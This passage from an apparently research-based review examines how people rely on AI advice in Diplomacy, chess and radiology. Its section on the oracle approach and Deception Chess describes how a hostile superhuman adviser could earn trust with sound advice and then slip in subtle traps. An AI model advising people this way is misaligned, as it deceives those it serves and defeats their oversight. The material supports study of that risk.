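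Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, into an adviser for *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. Cicero chooses moves better than people do but still communicates less well. The researchers organised 12 games with 41 players, including veterans and novices who did not know the rules beforehand. On each turn, they randomly gave a player suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither.

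| Share of suggestions accepted | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 32.6% | 6.4% |
| Messages | 6.3% | 3.4% |

Novices accepted move advice five times as often as veterans but still turned down two thirds of it. On average, 80% of the individual orders in a novice's plan matched the suggested ones at the start of a turn, and roughly 70% matched by the end. Gu and colleagues conclude that novices did not follow the advice blindly, because they moved away from it as they talked to other players and thought about their plans.

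It is hard to tell from these figures how much novices relied on the advice. A novice who rejected a set of suggested moves could still play most of the orders in it, so the acceptance rate understates the advice's influence. The match rate may overstate it, because some of the agreement could come from the program adapting to the player's messages and the moves already entered. Only a record of what novices had planned before seeing any advice could separate this adaptation from the advice's influence.

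The advice seemed to help. In the researchers' statistical model, players did about a twentieth of a point worse on each turn without it. They did best with both kinds of advice and slightly worse than usual with suggested messages alone. In five games where novices had both kinds, only one novice was eliminated early, and in the other four the novices finished with more points than they started with. But twelve games are too few for a precise estimate, and Cicero won eight of them, playing in seats that people left free.

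The veterans rejected about 94% of the moves suggested by a program that chooses moves better than people, but that doesn't prove they relied on it too little, because they often knew something that the program didn't take into account. When a player wanted an alliance, for example, the program sometimes recommended attacking the prospective ally. In one game, the player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. The program suggested messages to Russia to dodge responsibility for the attack. The player instead asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, for support, and held the city. As in Meehl's broken-leg case, the player used a fact that the program's advice didn't reflect. One success doesn't show that the veterans' other refusals were wise, and the experiment can't establish how many were, because it had no way to score each move.

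Players also used advice they did not formally accept. Many of their messages were small variations on the suggested ones. One player turned the program's suggestion, "bounce in Galicia again?", into a full sentence. A chess player either makes the recommended move or does not, but in a negotiation it is often impossible to say exactly where following the advice ends.

### Advisers that may want the player to lose

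Diplomacy players expect their rivals to lie but can assume that the program advising them is trying to help. Some AI safety researchers worry about future systems that are much more capable than people and may have hidden aims. One possible precaution is to build such a system as an oracle, which can answer questions but cannot act. People would then have to decide which answers to follow without being able to judge them fully.

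Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed using chess to study this problem. A player would receive advice from an oracle far stronger than either player. A random draw would decide whether the advice was designed to make the player win or lose. The player would know the odds but not the result, and a harmful oracle would be likely enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it. The experiment would test whether the player could use the advice to do better than by ignoring it.

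A player can benefit from following an adviser that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors and an oracle knows which one. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, a player who follows its advice wins with probability p, while one who guesses at random wins with probability 1/N. With ten doors, following the oracle is better than guessing even if it has only a 15% chance of being friendly. A hostile oracle can do little harm here, because the player would probably have chosen a wrong door anyway.

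The same reasoning applies to a whole game of chess. Let v be the player's chance of winning alone, f the chance when obeying a friendly oracle, and d the chance when obeying a hostile one. Blind obedience pays if

$$p > \frac{v-d}{f-d}$$

In an even game, v might be 0.5, f 0.9 and d 0.1, so the oracle would have to be friendly more than half of the time for its advice to be worth following. In a nearly lost position, with v at 0.05, f at 0.5 and d at 0, a probability above 0.1 that the oracle is friendly would be enough. The researchers therefore suggest tracking the player's chances during a game, to tell whether the player follows advice out of judgement or desperation.

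A player who can judge the advice at least partly could follow some of it and reject the rest. How well this works depends largely on how hard it is for a hostile oracle to avoid detection. The oracle can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to give good advice most of the time and save its bad advice for moves that look sound but turn out badly several moves later. Even then, the plan can fail. The opponent may miss the chance to punish the mistake, leaving the player ahead and alert to the deception, or the earlier good advice may have built a position so strong that the player wins without further help.

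The best move can look senseless to a human, and a suspicious player will reject it, so a friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand. The oracle also can't prove its good intentions by anything it says, because a hostile oracle could say the same. Mistrust protects the player from bad advice but also makes them rely too little on good advice.

Miller and colleagues wanted to use AI systems as the oracles, the player and the opponent at first, because training takes millions of games, and to have humans replace the AI player later. They would look for the lowest probability of an oracle being friendly at which the player still listens to it. The oracle approach would look worse if players ignored every oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if the limit were 20%. To test whether players were listening, they suggested having them choose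 a move before seeing the advice, which applies the judge–advisor set-up to chess.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, a group of volunteers tried a version with human advisers, called *Deception Chess*. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent with help from three advisers who were stronger than both. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player did not know which was which. The advisers could not use engines, and everyone discussed the moves in an online chat. The advisers stood in for AI systems that might or might not be trying to help.

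In the first game, the player's strength was equivalent to a rating of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers' to roughly 1500 to 1600. The organiser estimated the rating of the opponent, a version of the Komodo program, at 1200 to 1300. By these estimates, the player would have scored about one point in eleven games without advice, but won this game with the advisers' help.

The player had not worked out whom to trust, and at the end gave a 70% probability that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. That adviser had spent much of the game recommending good moves to gain trust. At one point the honest adviser mistakenly suggested an aggressive queen move, and the deceptive one warned that it might be a plot to get the queen trapped. The player believed the warning and chose a quieter move, which later analysis showed to be the best one.

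The game also supported Miller and colleagues' point about friendly advice. Near the end, the honest adviser found a pawn sacrifice that led to a simple win, but the player rejected it because it looked so suspicious. The adviser, who had also organised the game, wondered afterwards whether it would have been better not to suggest suspicious-looking moves, even good ones.

The second deceptive adviser was less successful. He recommended a pointless king move that everyone disliked and kept recommending it, though by then the player hardly trusted him. He reasoned that an honest adviser would not let two suspected liars talk them out of a move, so backing down would make him look guilty.

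In the second game, the player was new to chess, and the three advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The opponent was a weaker version of Komodo, nominally rated 1400. The player lost, and the decisive mistake was following a deceptive adviser's recommendation to capture a rook, which left the player's queen open to capture. The honest adviser insisted that the move was a terrible blunder, but time was running short and the player captured the rook at once.

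Yet this player was better at spotting liars. He said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who recommended the capture was lying. He had misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar, but when he learned there were two, he identified the other with 90% confidence. The result of a game is therefore a poor measure of how well someone judges advisers, since the first player won while trusting a liar and the second lost although he had identified one.

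Both players had to judge a move by how plausible it looked and by what the other advisers said against it. This was harder in the second game because the gap in skill was wider. The beginner could follow only a move or two ahead, so the advisers argued from general principles instead of concrete variations, which can be checked on the board. A liar can find a general principle in favour of almost any move.

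Two games can't establish much, since one win in two is statistically compatible with any true winning rate from about 1% to 99%. The same players played no comparison games with only honest advisers or with no advisers, so it's unknown how much the deception hurt their results. The second player was also confused about chess notation and made at least one move he had not intended. The advisers were ordinary club players, who made honest mistakes and saw only a little further ahead than their opponents. An engine-strength adviser would make few accidental mistakes and could set traps that no club player would see.

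The organiser ran only these two games, and no larger test with human players seems to have followed. Ciancarini and Pareschi list collaboration between humans and AI among the less explored topics in recent chess research. A quicker test might use single positions instead of whole games, since a three-hour game may contain only two or three critical moments when a deceptive adviser needs to lie.

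Bouacida and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a test, although nobody in it was trying to deceive. The casual player's answers were worse than random guesses, as a saboteur's might be, and 48 participants did not know whether they were seeing his answers or the master's. The researchers found no evidence that these participants could tell good advice from bad. However, the participants saw only the advisers' answers, without any arguments for them, and could not see how the advice worked out in a game.

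## What the human adds when the chess engine is stronger

The players in the experiments described so far had an adviser for a single game or session. Other chess players have used engines within the rules for more than two decades. Engines were fallible at first, but now no human can beat them, so these players' results show what a person can still add as the adviser improves.

### Advanced chess and the freestyle tournaments

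In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov tried a format he called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a PC during the game. He played a match in this format against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and they tied 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. He attributed the difference to the engines, which calculated short-term tactics for both players and so cancelled out his advantage in that skill. Ten games can't prove this, but when both players get help with a skill, the one who is weaker at it should benefit more.

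Between 2005 and 2008, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments let people enter alone, with engines, or in teams of any kind. (The Freestyle Chess in ChessBase's *Carlsen's 21st official world title* (2026) is a different game, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares.) Grandmasters with engines entered the first tournament, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers at once. Kasparov generalized from this result in a 2010 essay, arguing that a weak human with a machine and a good process had beaten both a strong computer and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. By process he meant how people work with their engines, such as which positions they examine more deeply and what they do when two engines disagree.

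One surprising winner is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the later tournaments gave it some support. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that teams of humans and engines, known as centaurs, consistently took first place in the eight tournaments even though engines alone were already stronger than any human, which is an example of synergy. The winners said it helped to know where their engine was better than they were and where it was worse.

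In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), the management researchers Krakowski, Luger and Raisch tested which human skills kept their value when players could use chess engines. According to Shoresh and Loewenstein's summary, players' results in ordinary tournaments did not correspond to the same players' results in freestyle tournaments, where engines are allowed. The three researchers concluded that success with an engine takes different skills from success without one, and speculated that these might be technical, such as analysing data or configuring the software.

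Extra playing strength made no visible difference among freestyle tournament players, but these players already knew a good deal about chess. The comparison therefore can't show that chess knowledge was useless, or how a complete beginner would have done. The players also chose their own hardware and teammates, which may have mattered more than any difference in skill.

### Kramnik's prepared line against Leko

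In the freestyle years, engines could still be badly wrong, and players could lose by copying their analysis. Vladimir Kramnik defended his world title against Peter Leko in Brissago, Switzerland, in 2004. Players can't consult engines during world championship games, but they use them beforehand to prepare their openings and memorise the results.

In the eighth game, Kramnik followed a prepared line in which he gave up his queen for a rook while one of his pawns advanced towards promotion. The computer analysis behind it favoured White but had not gone deep enough. Leko, working alone at the board, found a quiet queen move that gave him a winning attack, and Kramnik resigned seven moves later. (He won the final game of the match, which tied the score and let him keep the title.)

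This was overreliance in the strict sense, because Kramnik's team could have checked the line by letting an engine analyse it for longer. Once he reached the position in the game, he had to find the flaw himself with the clock running.

Chess trainers commonly warn students against memorising engine moves without learning the reasons for them. An opponent can leave the memorised line at any point, perhaps with a weaker move that the student never studied because the engine ranked it low. The student must then find the next moves unaided in a position that the engine rates highly, like the players in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment who had just received an action signal.

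### Why there was less to correct

Older engines searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by fairly crude rules. They made few mistakes in short tactical fights but often misjudged anything beyond the limit of their search, known as the horizon. For example, they might overlook a slow attack or favour an ending with an extra pawn that could never be turned into a win. A person who understood these weaknesses could tell when to overrule the engine. Faster searches and evaluation by neural networks have since removed most of these weaknesses.

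As engines improved, people had fewer chances to improve on the engine's move but just as many to spoil it. With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a move can only preserve that result or worsen it. If the engine's move always preserves it, the person can help only by choosing, among equally sound moves, the one most likely to lead the opponent into a mistake. This will seldom work against an opponent who also has an engine.

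The override threshold can be applied to a whole game. Suppose an engine playing alone would turn one draw into a loss every hundred games. A person who caught that mistake every time would gain half a point per hundred games. But if the same person also replaced one sound move per game with a different one, and one replacement in fifty turned a draw into a loss, the replacements would lose a full point per hundred games. The pair would do worse than the engine alone, even though the person had caught all of its errors and 98% of the replacements did no harm.

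### Draws in correspondence chess

People have gone furthest in pairing up with engines in correspondence chess, where players send their moves by post or through a server and have days to think about each one. In *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*, run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), for example, each player gets 50 days for every ten moves. The ICCF allows engines, so each side in a game is a person working with a machine.

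The Correspondence Chess League of America, or CCLA, has published the results of the first 32 world championship finals. As engines grew stronger, the share of draws rose from about a third to about nine tenths:

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 36% |
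| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 88% |

The 32nd final had 119 draws in 136 games, and the player who finished last lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Among the other 16 players, at most four of 120 games had a winner. In a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a commenter ran a couple of that last-place player's losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so bad moves were probably not the cause.

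Draws have since become even more common. The 33rd final ended in 2025 with ten players sharing the title. When 55 of its games had been drawn, a poster in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) said it would be no surprise if the only win came from someone miscopying the engine's move. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) put the share of draws in top tournaments at 80% to 90%. *Not all draws are the same* (2025), by the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, put it at around 98% in many tournaments.

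The finals show that one pair of human and engine can hardly ever beat another, so whatever skill the players still have rarely affects the result. The high draw rate doesn't prove that people add nothing, because better play leads to more draws whether it comes from the person or the engine, and someone who improves on the engine's move in a drawn position usually gets no extra points. The finals also can't measure whether a human and engine play better together than the engine does alone, because no engine competes in them alone.

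One response is to score draws more finely. In November 2025, Nickel started a 78-game tournament to test a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win counts 5–0, and a draw counts 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 otherwise. This scoring could reveal small differences between players that ordinary scoring hides, though material is an imperfect measure of who played better. One reader objected that correspondence chess is no longer needed, because an engine championship already offers the same contest without human players.

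### What a correspondence champion contributed

Jon Edwards won the 32nd title with two wins and no losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he credits considerable luck and says one of his wins came from a clerical error. He also describes three games in which he thinks he saw further than the engines of the time.

In one game, a published opening book recommended castling on move 21, which led to an ending with an extra pawn for White. Engines favoured this line, but Black could block the dark squares and hold the draw. Edwards instead offered an exchange of rooks that led to a different ending, which he judged to be winning, and he won on move 77. The engines couldn't search far enough ahead to tell the two endings apart.

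In another, played in 2017 against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards prepared a bishop move that seems to lose a piece. White's win becomes clear only after four more moves, with a bishop sacrifice. Edwards, who chose where to look and used the engine to check what he found, calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

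The third game is from the championship final, against Sergey Osipov, who played Black. Edwards chose an opening that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately and that would keep the pawns locked together, so that Edwards could manoeuvre behind them for a long time. He planned to induce Osipov to push one pawn step by step until Black's position became indefensible. By move 71 the pawn had taken the first steps. Edwards believed he could force the next one, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

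Both wins came before engines adopted neural networks. The new engines can't have made human ideas worthless immediately, but the only example from after the change is a draw. Edwards thinks long manoeuvres in locked positions may be the main hope left to human players. When he ran his favourite old games through the new engines, nearly all of them contained serious mistakes.

Edwards's knowledge of his opponents may remain useful for longer. An engine searching for the best move doesn't consider that Osipov once mishandled a particular opening, so a player who knows this has private information that can justify overriding the engine. The human also chooses what to analyse. According to the blog post *A Top Corrspondence Player Reveals His Secrets* (2025), Edwards advises players to concentrate on games in which the engine rates their position as better, to try dozens of continuations there,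 and to ignore positions evaluated at exactly 0.00. This is process in Kasparov's sense, though it now helps a player only if the opponent's engine has missed something.

### Teams of a humanlike program and a stronger one

Human players can't play the thousands of games needed to measure a small contribution, so Shoresh and Loewenstein used programs to simulate teams. One member was a 1900-rated version of Maia, a neural network trained on human games to play as people do. The other was Leela, a network that had learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" decided which one to play.

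In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and each team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

| Who chose the move | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Manager: Stockfish with a very short search | 0.48 |
| Manager: Stockfish with longer searches (best result) | 0.50 |
| Manager: a network trained to pick the better partner | 0.54 |
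| Manager: an "oracle" that could play out both moves | 0.80 |

The teams clearly did better than either member. Stockfish as a manager gained little from searching further, even though it would have scored 0.94 playing alone with its longest search. It evaluated moves as if a strong player would continue the game, but Maia and Leela continued it instead. The weaker players in Narayanan and colleagues' study had trouble with engine moves for the same reason.

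The trained network did better even though it saw only the position and not the two suggested moves. It learned from game results which partner to trust. This supports Kasparov's view that handling the partners well matters more than being the strongest player. But the network's attention to pieces under attack suggests that it had learned some chess, so Shoresh and Loewenstein think a person with no knowledge of the game would probably fail at this job.

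Human players would benefit if the network followed a simple rule when assigning positions to Maia or Leela. In the early 1980s, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, especially with pawn structures. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar patterns in features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, but found only small differences between the positions given to Maia and to Leela.

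The team's advantage disappeared as the gap in strength between the partners grew. The researchers kept Maia the same, replaced Leela with stronger networks, and strengthened the opponent so that Leela alone always scored about half. Stockfish and the trained network still made the team better than Leela alone at the first step, but not at the next two.

The oracle still improved the team considerably at every step. The researchers take this as proof that a much weaker partner has something to offer, but that conclusion is too strong, because part of the gain must come from knowing the outcomes in advance, which no human manager can. The oracle could simulate the opponent's replies and see how the game would end after each move. Suppose two moves each lead to a win half of the time and a loss otherwise, independently of each other. Someone who could play out both games before choosing would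 win 75% of the time, even if both moves had been picked at random. The realistic managers are the better guide, and their results fit the history of centaur chess, in which people helped while the gap in strength was moderate. But Leela played without any search here, so even the strongest of these teams is weaker than a correspondence player's engine.

### A few decisive moves

In the unequal teams, the oracle rarely used Maia's move, so what gain there was came from a few decisions. The same seems true when the weaker side gets occasional help from the stronger. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, simulated games in which White received up to three moves from a top engine. White's average score rose from about 0.51 without help to 0.84 with it.

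This score counts draws as half a win, so it is not a win rate of 84%. The players were engines weakened to a rating of 1500. They turned good positions into points more reliably than people with that rating, so Keren treats the scores as an approximate upper bound for humans. The three moves came at well-chosen moments, whereas five engine moves at random moments raised the score only to 0.59.

A player who takes three moves from an engine in a 40-move game still chooses more than 90% of their moves. By that count the player relies little on the engine, but those three moves would change the result of many games. How much control the engine has depends on which decisions it makes as well as how many.

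### When players hand over control

A person working with an engine therefore needs to recognise the decisions that matter. Hand-and-brain chess gives some idea of how people do this. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players each played a full game with an AI partner against a program of about their own strength. On every turn, the player chose whether to be the "brain", which names the piece to move, or the "hand", which makes the move, and the AI took the other role.

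The partner was a version of Maia rated 1500, so this did not test how people work with a superhuman engine. The players, whose ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, didn't know how strong their partner was and had to work it out from its moves.

Over 1,167 moves, the players split their time almost evenly between the brain, who names the piece to move, and the hand, who chooses where it goes. They switched roles on about a third of their turns. Many felt that the brain had more control, and they took that role when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or leave the AI few ways to blunder. They let the AI name the piece when they faced too many options, particularly in the opening, or were short of time. Beforehand, 14 of the 21 had said they would rather be the hand and let their partner name the piece if the partner was stronger.

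A single bad move could change how a player treated the AI. One player began restricting the AI's choices after it lost a knight. Two others suspected that it was playing badly on purpose, because they could not otherwise explain why it alternated between good and terrible moves. Another had doubts but kept relying on it, reasoning that it might have seen further ahead. Some players tested it on an easy decision, which is a simple way to learn about an adviser before the choice matters.

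Players showed little sign of switching roles at the right moments. Nargund and colleagues measured how critical each position was and found no clear difference between turns when players switched and turns when they didn't. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, by Yang, had reported more switching in complex positions, but it drew on an earlier stage of the project with only eight players. Players looked around the board more before they switched, which suggests they were reacting to their own uncertainty.

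The moves that followed a switch were also worse, losing an average of 0.79 pawns by Stockfish's evaluation, compared with 0.60 when players kept their role. Switching may have caused part of this, since players had to think about who should decide as well as about the position, which one called "double thinking". But players may also have switched when they were already confused and would have made worse moves in either role. Only an experiment that assigned switches at random could separate the two explanations.

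## How doctors and officials use an AI's finding

When a radiologist or a benefits official misjudges an AI's advice, a patient may go untreated or a family may lose its income, whereas a chess player who makes that mistake loses a game. Radiologists and officials also have years of training in the decisions they make. Many experiments have tested whether training protects people from bad advice, but few have involved real consequences for a patient or a citizen.

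### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

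| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested the wrong category, they gave the right one about twice as often as the other groups, but were still wrong more than half of the time. All three groups rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have got 70% right. The rates in the table imply that the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%.

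The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have made alone. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool marking suspicious areas. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The typical reader found 71% of these alone but only 39% with the tool.

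These are omission errors, like those in the flight simulator. Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer fixations on these cases when readers used the tool (0.44 per second instead of 0.47). This drop is small compared with the number of cancers missed, so readers may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them.

The tool's false alarms did not have a similar effect. When it wrongly marked something, readers gave a correct all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% without it. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and one possible explanation is that low scores reassured readers about areas that already worried them. On one normal mammogram, where the tool's marks scored 35% and 10%, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool and only two did with it.

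### How far experience helps

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that experience gave stronger protection against the AI's mistakes. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

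Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which a chatbot's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

But whether the advice is correct can matter more than who receives it. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. The participants decided first without AI and then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with an incorrect one, a difference that would take someone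 from 40% right to 87%. Long work experience raised the odds by a factor of 1.9, and good performance without AI raised them by a factor of 2.4. Trust in AI made no significant difference, which fits Musso and Kappes' finding that attitudes had little effect on how much investors used advice.

Experience can also lead doctors to reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), doctors diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own.

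| Doctors who first disagreed with the AI | Accepted its answer | Correct when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 66% | 42% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 84% | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 80% | 17% (8 of 48) |

Professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as senior residents did, but their overrides were no more likely to be right. No group passed the test of being right in more than half of its overrides. That test strictly applies only to questions with two possible answers, though, and here the AI may also have been wrong in some cases where the override was wrong. When doctors first disagreed with the AI but then accepted its answer, that answer was correct 96% of the time.

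Clinicians may accept an AI's wrong advice even when they notice that something is wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones. Yet they accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones.

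### Agreement and influence

In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues tried to separate an AI's influence on doctors from mere agreement with it. They analysed four studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The studies covered about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, though the listed group sizes add up to 314. They overlap with the seven clinical datasets that Campagner re-examined with other colleagues, and both include the same seven orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays.

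The researchers distinguish reliance, the observable choice to follow or override advice, from influence, a change of mind that the advice produces, including a change in how sure the person is. Their influence index compares how well the clinician's answers matched the AI's before and after the advice. It first corrects both figures for the matches that chance alone would produce:

$$\text{influence index} = \text{agreement}_{\text{final}} - \text{agreement}_{\text{first}}$$

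An index of zero means that the clinicians' answers moved no closer to the AI's.

| | Knee MRI | Heartbeat ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 3% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Odds of rejecting right advice, relative to accepting it | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
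| Odds of following wrong advice, relative to rejecting it | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Final answers matched the AI's at almost the same rate for knee MRIs and spinal X-rays, but the orthopaedists switched to the AI's answer six times as often as the radiologists did. Across all four studies, clinicians' final answers matched the AI's in 79% of cases. They had agreed with it from the start in 72% of cases and switched to its answer in 7%.

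The last two rows show that wrong advice seldom misled these clinicians. Those reading knee MRIs and endoscopy videos rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it. Less experienced or less confident people were more open to advice. When novices reading ECGs received the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, they changed about a quarter of their answers, always to the AI's.

Campagner and colleagues also propose a measure of appropriate influence, which compares the share of cases with good reliance to the share expected by chance. For knee MRIs the result was −0.59, which they took as a sign that radiologists overlooked correct advice too often. That score probably exaggerates the problem, because when the radiologist and the AI are both right, the case counts as good reliance only if the radiologist becomes more confident. The radiologists were right 79% of the time and the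 AI 80%, so if their errors were independent, both would be right in 63% of cases. A radiologist who was already certain in all of those cases and handled every other case perfectly would show good reliance in only 37% of cases, compared with about 55% expected by chance, according to the researchers' figures.

### When two readings share the same evidence

Doctors can also adjust their estimates towards those of an accurate AI without becoming more accurate themselves. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of disease. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability estimates, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the pooled judgment of five chest specialists, because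 many of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. It separated sick from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain.

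An ideal reasoner can't do worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have combined the two readings badly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{P(\text{AI's finding}\mid\text{disease})}{P(\text{AI's finding}\mid\text{no disease})} + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here q is the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's finding, and p is the probability afterwards. An ideal reasoner would set the weights b and d to 1 and count only what the AI's finding adds to the radiologist's own reading. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. The model also fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's finding as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image.

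A small example shows how these two errors interact. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 sick patients and 180 healthy ones. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability of disease at 31% (80 out of 260). An AI that flags 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones then flags this patient. If the flag is based on separate evidence, it makes the odds of disease four times as high, which raises the probability to 64%. But if the AI flags exactly those patients who have the shadow, its flag adds no information and the probability is still 31%. A radiologist who gives every flag a weight of 0.26 would estimate 39% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

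The radiologist may even move in the wrong direction. Suppose another AI gives each patient a low, middling or high score:

| Patients | Low score | Middling score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with the shadow | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, with the shadow | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Sick, without the shadow | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Healthy, without the shadow | 690 | 30 | 0 |

Among patients with a middling score, 17% are sick (30 out of 180), compared with 10% of patients overall, so a middling score on its own is evidence of disease. But among patients who have both the shadow and a middling score, only 14% are sick (20 out of 140), because most sick patients with the shadow get a high score. A radiologist who has already seen the shadow should therefore lower the estimate from 31% to 14% when the score is middling. A radiologist who treats the score as evidence separate from the shadow, and gives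 it a weight of 0.26, raises the estimate to 34%.

If radiologists only gave the AI too little weight, they would move too little but in the right direction, and its help would still do some good. Neglecting the overlap is what makes the help harmful. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by sorting the readings according to how someone who neglects the overlap would move:

| Predicted move | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
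|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first row and the losses in the other two almost exactly cancel out.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that radiologists should work separately from the AI. In their calculations for one type of finding, the best arrangement when a missed disease is very harmful leaves about half of the cases to the AI alone. Radiologists handle most of the rest without seeing its estimate. This result depends on how poorly these radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own reading. If they had combined the two correctly, far more cases would have benefited from using both.

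### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

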